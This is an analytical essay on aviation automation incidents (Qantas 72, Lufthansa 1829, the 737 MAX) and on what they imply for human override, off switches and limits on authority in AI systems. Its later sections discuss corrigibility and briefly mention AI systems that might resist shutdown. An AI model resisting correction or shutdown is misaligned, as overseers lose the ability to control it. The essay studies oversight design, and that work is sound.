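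On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send bursts of false values. According to *In-flight upset*, the final report by Australia's accident investigator (ATSB, 2011), the unit had probably been labelling the value of one measurement as another. Two minutes after the bursts began, false angle-of-attack values led the computers to pitch the nose down, although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. The computers pitched the nose down a second time on the same flight (ATSB, 2009). A thread on a pilots' forum, *Qantas A330 Emergency Landing in Learmonth*, quotes an ATSB briefing that put the steepest nose-down pitch at about 8.5 degrees.

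The pilots brought the aircraft back to level flight, declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, on Australia's west coast, about an hour later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened when the nose first dropped.

The autopilot had already disconnected before the first pitch-down, so switching it off could not have prevented the dive. The pilots could recover afterwards, but no manual override could have protected people who hit the ceiling in the first moments. Protecting them required stopping the false command inside the computers.

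The other two air data units worked correctly throughout, so the computers had enough good data to reject the bad. The ATSB found that their method for doing so was generally very effective but could not handle several false spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. The flaw caused a pitch-down only this once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Air data units on two other flights had the same kind of fault without upsetting the aircraft, so the fault was dangerous only when the spikes happened to fall in a particular pattern.

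Airbus redesigned the method, and the manufacturer of the air data unit improved its detection of transmission errors. Neither change relied on pilots reacting differently.

### Lufthansa 1829, 2014

The protection worked against a crew for much longer on 5 November 2014. A Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three AOA vanes froze, eight minutes after takeoff. Both stuck at about 4.5 degrees, a normal reading at the time. But the protection activates at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies faster. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees at Mach 0.675, so the frozen readings were now above it.

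The commander saw the band marking the protection rise unusually fast on his speed display. The co-pilot disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose a little, and the protection took effect at once. He pulled his sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose kept dropping and the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over and pulled his sidestick fully back, which stopped the descent after the aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet.

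The aircraft was now level, but to keep it level the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back for over 50 minutes, with no autopilot and little nose-up trim. The crew found no procedure that fitted the situation. They reset two of the flight computers, one after the other, without effect, and then exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground.

The first suggestion was to switch off air data unit 3, because a fault message had named the third AOA vane, the only one still working. The flight control computers had already rejected its readings because they differed from those of the other two, so switching the unit off changed nothing. The crew turned it back on. Sixteen minutes later the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen and that switching off unit 2 might be enough.

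This worked immediately. With unit 3 rejected and unit 2 off, the computers no longer had two sources to rely on and changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections. The commander could relax the stick, and the automatic trim and the autopilot worked again. The crew flew on for nearly an hour, learning how the aircraft behaved in this condition, and landed safely.

A month later Airbus told operators to deal with the fault by switching off two of the three air data units. It warned that in some cases even holding the sidestick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. Europe's regulator made the procedure compulsory the next day and required airlines to inform their crews before the next flight. Like the FAA's directive of November 2018, the procedure was a stopgap that relied on pilots. But it was quick, removed the faulty function and left the pilots with normal control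 forces and working trim, whereas the 2018 checklist could leave a crew unable to turn the trim wheel.

### How the four flights compare with the MAX

| Flight | Did the crew know the function existed? | Did the natural control input stop it? | Did an off switch leave the aircraft flyable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandinavian 751 | No | Only while the captain held the throttle | It would have stopped the added power, but nobody used it |
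| China Airlines 140 | Yes, but probably not that it would trim against them | No, pushing the column caused more opposing trim | Only if the pilots then retrimmed |
| Qantas 72 | Almost certainly, as the protections are basic to the type | The crew recovered, but too late to prevent injuries | The autopilot was already off, and the protections stayed on |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Yes, but not this failure | In part; the commander had to keep pulling | Yes, with trim and autopilot restored |
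| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 | Lion Air's crew apparently did not; Ethiopian's had instructions | No, the stabilizer kept moving while they pulled | Only if they trimmed before using it |

Knowing that an automatic function exists is evidently not enough for a crew to stop it quickly. The Lufthansa commander had more than 12,000 hours on the A320 family and saw the protection band moving, yet the crew took almost an hour, with the technicians' help, to find the right switch. They had that long because they were at 27,000 feet. At the height where MCAS first acted on Flight 302, a loss of 4,000 feet would have been fatal. Not knowing about a function did more obvious harm at Scandinavian Airlines, where the captain could have ended the automatic increase in power by pressing a switch within reach once.

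The China Airlines flight is the closest mechanical match to the MAX crashes. In each, a pilot used the elevators to oppose an automatic system that was moving the stabilizer, and the stabilizer overpowered the elevators. The A300's system was trimming in response to the pilot's own push, so letting go would have helped to end the conflict, although the aircraft would then have climbed away. MCAS kept trimming because of a false reading, whatever the pilot did with the column.

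The two aircraft also differed after the pilots switched the automation off. The China Airlines crew had working electric trim but did not realise how much they needed it, while the Ethiopian crew knew they needed trim but the cutout switches had disabled their electric trim.

### When the wrong sensors agree

Comparing several vanes avoids relying on one, but the method depends on sensors failing one at a time, or at least in different ways. The Lufthansa aircraft continuously compared three vanes. When two of them froze at nearly the same angle, the computers treated the only correct reading as the error.

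Comparing the vanes is still a reasonable remedy, because a single bad vane, as on both MAX accident flights, is much more likely than two that fail in the same way. But two vanes that froze together would also pass the check on the redesigned MAX, so the limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer still matters. A third vane would not necessarily help in that case.

Identical sensors on the same aircraft are exposed to the same weather and maintenance, so they could plausibly fail together. The manufacturer examined the Lufthansa vanes with the BFU present and found no contamination or defect that explained why they had stuck. The cause was clearer for an A320 that crashed near Perpignan, France, in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and water inside two of its AOA sensors froze during the flight, according to the Flight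 Safety Foundation.

Frozen vanes can activate a protection that nobody needs, but at Perpignan they blocked one that the pilots were counting on. As the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the stall protection, the vanes' readings no longer rose with the real angle of attack. A forum thread, *Airbus crash/training flight*, quotes the official finding that the blockage "made it impossible for these protections to trigger".

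A better check is whether each vane's readings are plausible on their own. The Lufthansa readings stayed constant for about an hour and a half while the aircraft climbed, turned, dived and levelled off. A working vane would have moved, and a computer could in principle detect the lack of movement without comparing one vane with another.

### The case for giving automation the last word

Flight envelope protection exists because crews sometimes stall aircraft that are able to fly, and they may be too confused to respond correctly to a warning. In 2009 an Air France A330 lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic when ice blocked the probes that measure them. The co-pilots responded with nose-up inputs that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but the pilots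 did not recognise the stall.

The loss of airspeed data had put the flight controls into alternate law, the same mode in which the Lufthansa crew recovered, so the protection that might have kept the aircraft from stalling was not available. Dropping the protection is sensible when its data are unreliable, but pilots can then lose it just when their instruments are failing.

When the data are good, the protection can save a crew that has not noticed any danger. On 20 July 2012, the speed of an Air France A321 fell unnoticed during an approach to Paris until the protection activated. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, recorded no damage or injuries in *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). Such incidents attract little attention, so a list of accidents makes automation with this kind of authority look worse than it is.

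The protection also lets pilots use more of the wing's capability. In normal operation, pulling the sidestick fully back gives the highest angle of attack the system allows. A pilot trying to avoid a hillside can therefore pull as hard as possible without having to judge where the stall begins. In an aircraft without such a limit, the same pull could cause a stall.

The protection has also activated falsely. One such pitch-down in 28 million flight hours is a good record, but the Lufthansa flight shows that this figure does not cover every way bad AOA data can trigger the protection. Nobody can count the stalls it has prevented, so its benefits and harms cannot be compared precisely. There is still a strong case for its authority, because stalls have killed hundreds of people and pilots have repeatedly failed to recognise them. After both incidents, Airbus kept the protection and tried to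 deal with the false activations, in one case by improving the data checks and in the other by giving crews a way to switch it off.

The case for letting MCAS override pilots was much weaker, since the FAA later accepted that the MAX could fly and land safely without it. Little would have been lost by having it shut down for the rest of the flight if a pilot pulled back on the column or the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed.

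## The MAX as an example in arguments about AI that people can override

Writers on AI have cited the MAX since 2019, although MCAS was a short set of fixed rules that did not learn or plan. Some use it to argue that people should stay in charge of machines, while others use it to argue that off switches should be safe to use or that automation should have less power. Several write that the pilots could not override MCAS, which is only partly true.

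### A failure of corrigibility?

A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. A 2019 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, applied this idea to the MAX under the title *Boeing 737 MAX MCAS as an agent corrigibility failure*. It describes MCAS as a specialised AI, "if reaching a bit", that fought its human handlers. The post contrasts MCAS with a car's cruise control, which the driver can switch off by pressing the brake or override for as long as they press the accelerator.

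Column cutout on the 737 NG worked somewhat like the brake pedal in a car on cruise control, and the MAX's thumb switches worked more like the accelerator. But when the driver releases the accelerator, cruise control returns to the speed the driver chose, whereas MCAS added a new movement to whatever mistrim was left. The post is wrong that pilots had to disengage the autopilot to stop MCAS, because MCAS acted only when the autopilot was already off.

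The author concedes that the formal definition of corrigibility is about programmers, not pilots, and that MCAS would probably not have resisted a software update. Boeing did later rewrite the software, and nothing in MCAS prevented it. MCAS had no aim of staying in control. It resisted pilots only because of the reset rule, under which each press of a thumb switch allowed another command. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions systems that might actively prevent people from shutting them down, but the MAX provides no evidence either way about those.

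One reader of the post saw a user-interface problem and argued that software between a person and a machine should either do exactly what the person wants or detect when a request is unclear. The Lion Air captain made his request clear enough by trimming nose-up more than 20 times, but MCAS did not track how often he did so. Another reader pointed out that a safety measure had made the aircraft less safe. The FAA's later finding that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS supports this.

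Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, also draws the lesson that AI should be corrigible, so that people can intervene "without resistance". That is sensible advice, but Tallam's diagnosis of MCAS is weaker. Tallam partly attributes the failure to "goal misgeneralization", in which a trained system applies a learned goal wrongly in new conditions, but MCAS had no learned goal and followed its rules correctly on a false reading. Tallam also criticises MCAS for not refining its behaviour as a learning system would. Boeing corrected MCAS by adding more fixed rules, and a learning system given the same false reading might have done no better and would have been harder for engineers to test.

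### Keeping a human in charge

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that designers wrongly assume more automation means less human control. He treats the two as separate scales and wants most complex systems to score high on both. He marks excessive automation and excessive human control as danger zones at the edges of his chart, and puts MCAS in the first.

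Ben Shneiderman's 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, opens with the two crashes. He says the designers left MCAS out of the manual because they believed it could not fail, and Killoran and Park give much the same explanation in their review, *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*. This explanation conflicts with the record, which shows that Boeing's engineers had considered a false activation and expected pilots to counter it. The company's wish to avoid simulator training better explains the omission.

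Shneiderman's essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the crashes among the results of an "autonomy-first approach". That is an odd description of MCAS, which was meant to make the control column feel heavier to a pilot flying by hand. Boeing had kept the pilot in charge, and its safety assessment depended on the pilot correcting the trim quickly and fully.

Some of Shneiderman's other ideas fit the accidents better. In the 2020 draft he recommended software guards that check whether a program's inputs are permissible and its outputs acceptable. Boeing's redesign does roughly this by comparing the two vanes and limiting the stabilizer's movement. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) also suggested dividing control by time, as with a thermostat managing the heating minute by minute while the homeowner decides on the hours and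 seasons. The original MAX had this the wrong way round, because the pilot had control while pressing the switch and MCAS determined what happened afterwards.

Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with automation, spoke for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society at a congressional hearing in December 2019. Her testimony, Endsley (2019), in *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, sets out seven design principles. One is that "the user should be in command", and she thought that pilots should have been able to overcome MCAS with the column as easily as other electric trim. The remaining six ask for:

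- automation that checks its data against several sources
- displays of what the automation is doing and why
- training that includes practice with failures
- less workload and distraction
- alarms with only one meaning
- help in working out how several alarms are connected

Endsley's case is stronger than a general call for human control because it specifies what a person in charge needs. She cited a NASA study in which pilots responded correctly to 86 percent of the "textbook" emergencies they had trained for, but to only 7 percent of emergencies they had not trained for. She also cited an FAA study which found that more than 60 percent of women, and between 15 and 65 percent of men depending on age, could not produce the short-term control force that US rules assume.

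Endsley also wrote that as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice a failure and less able to take over, a problem that matters for AI in general. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes a similar point about people who supervise AI and come to trust its decisions even when those decisions defy common sense. This problem does little to explain the struggle over the trim, since the pilots were flying by hand and had no reason to trust MCAS, but it may explain why the Ethiopian crew did not reduce thrust. Endsley thought they had probably relied on the autothrottle to manage their speed, unaware that it was no longer doing so.

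An override can also be too easy to trigger, and it is only safe if the people in the cockpit know it has happened. On Aeroflot Flight 593 in 1994, a pilot let his son sit at the controls, believing that the autopilot was flying. The boy turned the wheel far enough to disconnect part of the autopilot, the pilots apparently missed the warning, and the aircraft crashed.

### An off switch that leaves a working system

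The Ethiopian crew switched MCAS off and still crashed, so their flight is the better example for anyone designing an off switch. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, similarly warns that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall, and that cutting a machine's power may release whatever it is holding. The survey therefore separates restarting software from recovering the machine's physical state. On Flight 302, the cutout switches stopped the software but left the stabilizer out of trim and the electric trim disabled.

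The survey recommends fallbacks that do not depend on the failed components. The trim wheel met this condition, but the crew could not turn it. A fallback has to work without the automation, even in the worst state the automation can create.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on AI agents, argues that the law should limit what an agent can make irreversible before a stop takes effect. The mistrim on Flight 302 was reversible in principle, but not by hand at the speed the plane was flying. The article also calls for equipment that AI controls to have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use without technical knowledge. The MAX's cutout switches show how difficult that is to provide. They were easy to reach and move, but a pilot had to know to trim first to use them safely.

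*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes an option between shutting a system down fully and letting it run. Its example is a driver who switches off an assistance system and forgets to switch it back on. An "intervention button" would interrupt the system for a set time, and the system would then resume and signal that it had. People might use such a button more readily than an emergency stop, which can require a costly restart.

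The thumb switches on the original MAX, in effect an intervention button with a five-second timer and no signal, show what can go wrong with the idea. If the reason for intervening remains when the time runs out, the person has to intervene again and may not know why. A signal would have helped the Lion Air crew, though less than a rule that a second or third interruption switches the function off until somebody turns it back on.

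### Limiting what the automation can do

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, draws the narrower lesson that a safety-relevant decision must never rest on a single unvalidated source of data. The accident record firmly supports this, since on each aircraft one bad vane was enough to set off MCAS. But checking the data is not a complete protection. On the Lufthansa flight in 2014, two frozen vanes outvoted the one that worked.

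A limit on the automation's total effect still works when the data checks fail. *Human-controllable AI* suggests reducing the speed or scope of an AI system's decisions to suit the people supervising it. For MCAS, scope mattered more, because slower commands would still have added up over several minutes.

*Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes MCAS as having "performed as designed" while holding "unchecked authority" over the control surfaces. The first description is accurate, but the second is slightly too strong because each command had a limit, although nothing limited their sum until the stabilizer reached its stop. The paper uses the crashes to argue for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. Such a proof would probably not have prevented the accidents, because the specification itself allowed repeated commands. Boeing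 would first have had to specify that MCAS must never move the stabilizer further than a pilot could counteract with the column, a requirement it adopted only after the second crash.

The MAX is therefore stronger evidence for limiting the automation than for the other two lessons. A limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in total would have helped both crews without requiring them to know or do anything new. A better off switch might have saved Flight 302, but the crew of Flight 610 never used the one they had. Boeing thought its design already kept a human in charge.

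The lesson may be hard to transfer to AI, however. Engineers could limit MCAS because it controlled a single number, the position of the stabilizer, and because the aircraft could do without it. An AI agent that writes software or handles a company's money can do harm in many ways, and no single measurement covers them all. Engineers can limit its spending or its access to files, but this also makes it less useful, whereas limiting MCAS had very little effect on the aircraft's usefulness.

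### Who should check the design

Two papers from 2026 focus more on the institution that approved the MAX's controls than on the controls themselves. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with Boeing and with NASA before the Challenger disaster. Normalization of deviance means that an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. The paper calls for outside evaluators who do not depend on AI companies for funding or access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that Boeing self-certified 96 percent of the MAX's parts, and also concludes that AI auditors must be independent. It argues for private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries.

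Barkett and colleagues write that the pilots on both flights were "unable to override the system before impact", but the captain of Flight 610 reversed MCAS repeatedly for more than five minutes, and the Ethiopian crew disabled it for two and a half minutes. The error does not undermine their main argument, and the Joint Authorities panel's view of the FAA's limited involvement supports that argument.

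Independence was not enough after the Lion Air crash, though. The FAA still let the MAX fly, partly because one crew had landed safely. That is a good example, within the regulator, of what Barkett and colleagues call "false assurance from prior success".

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption resembles the 737's long reliance on an old certificate.

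Article 14 would not have governed the MAX directly. For aviation, the EU only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. MCAS, with its fixed rules, would probably not have counted as AI anyway. But the article's wording, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, can be compared with the controls that the original MAX had:

| What people must be able to do | The MAX on paper | The MAX in flight |
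|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | No; the manuals left MCAS out | The Lion Air crews apparently did not know that it existed |
| Override or reverse its output | Yes, with the thumb switches | This worked each time, but MCAS could act again after five seconds |
| Stop it with a button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state | Yes, with the cutout switches, and the trim wheel as a fallback | MCAS stopped, but Flight 302 was badly out of trim and its crew could not turn the wheel |

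Boeing could have claimed to meet the second and third requirements, and an inspector working from the design documents might well have agreed. The weak point in that claim was whether the aircraft would be in a "safe state". The inspector would have found the problem only by moving the stabilizer several degrees out of trim at high speed, using the cutout switches and then trying to turn the trim wheel by hand.

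Article 14 does not explicitly require that an override last or that an off switch leave people with the other controls they need. It does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a strict regulator could interpret that word as requiring both. *The Law of Stop* points out that the Act uses permissive wording in its separate provisions on robustness, where redundancy "may" be a way to achieve robustness and "may" include backup plans.
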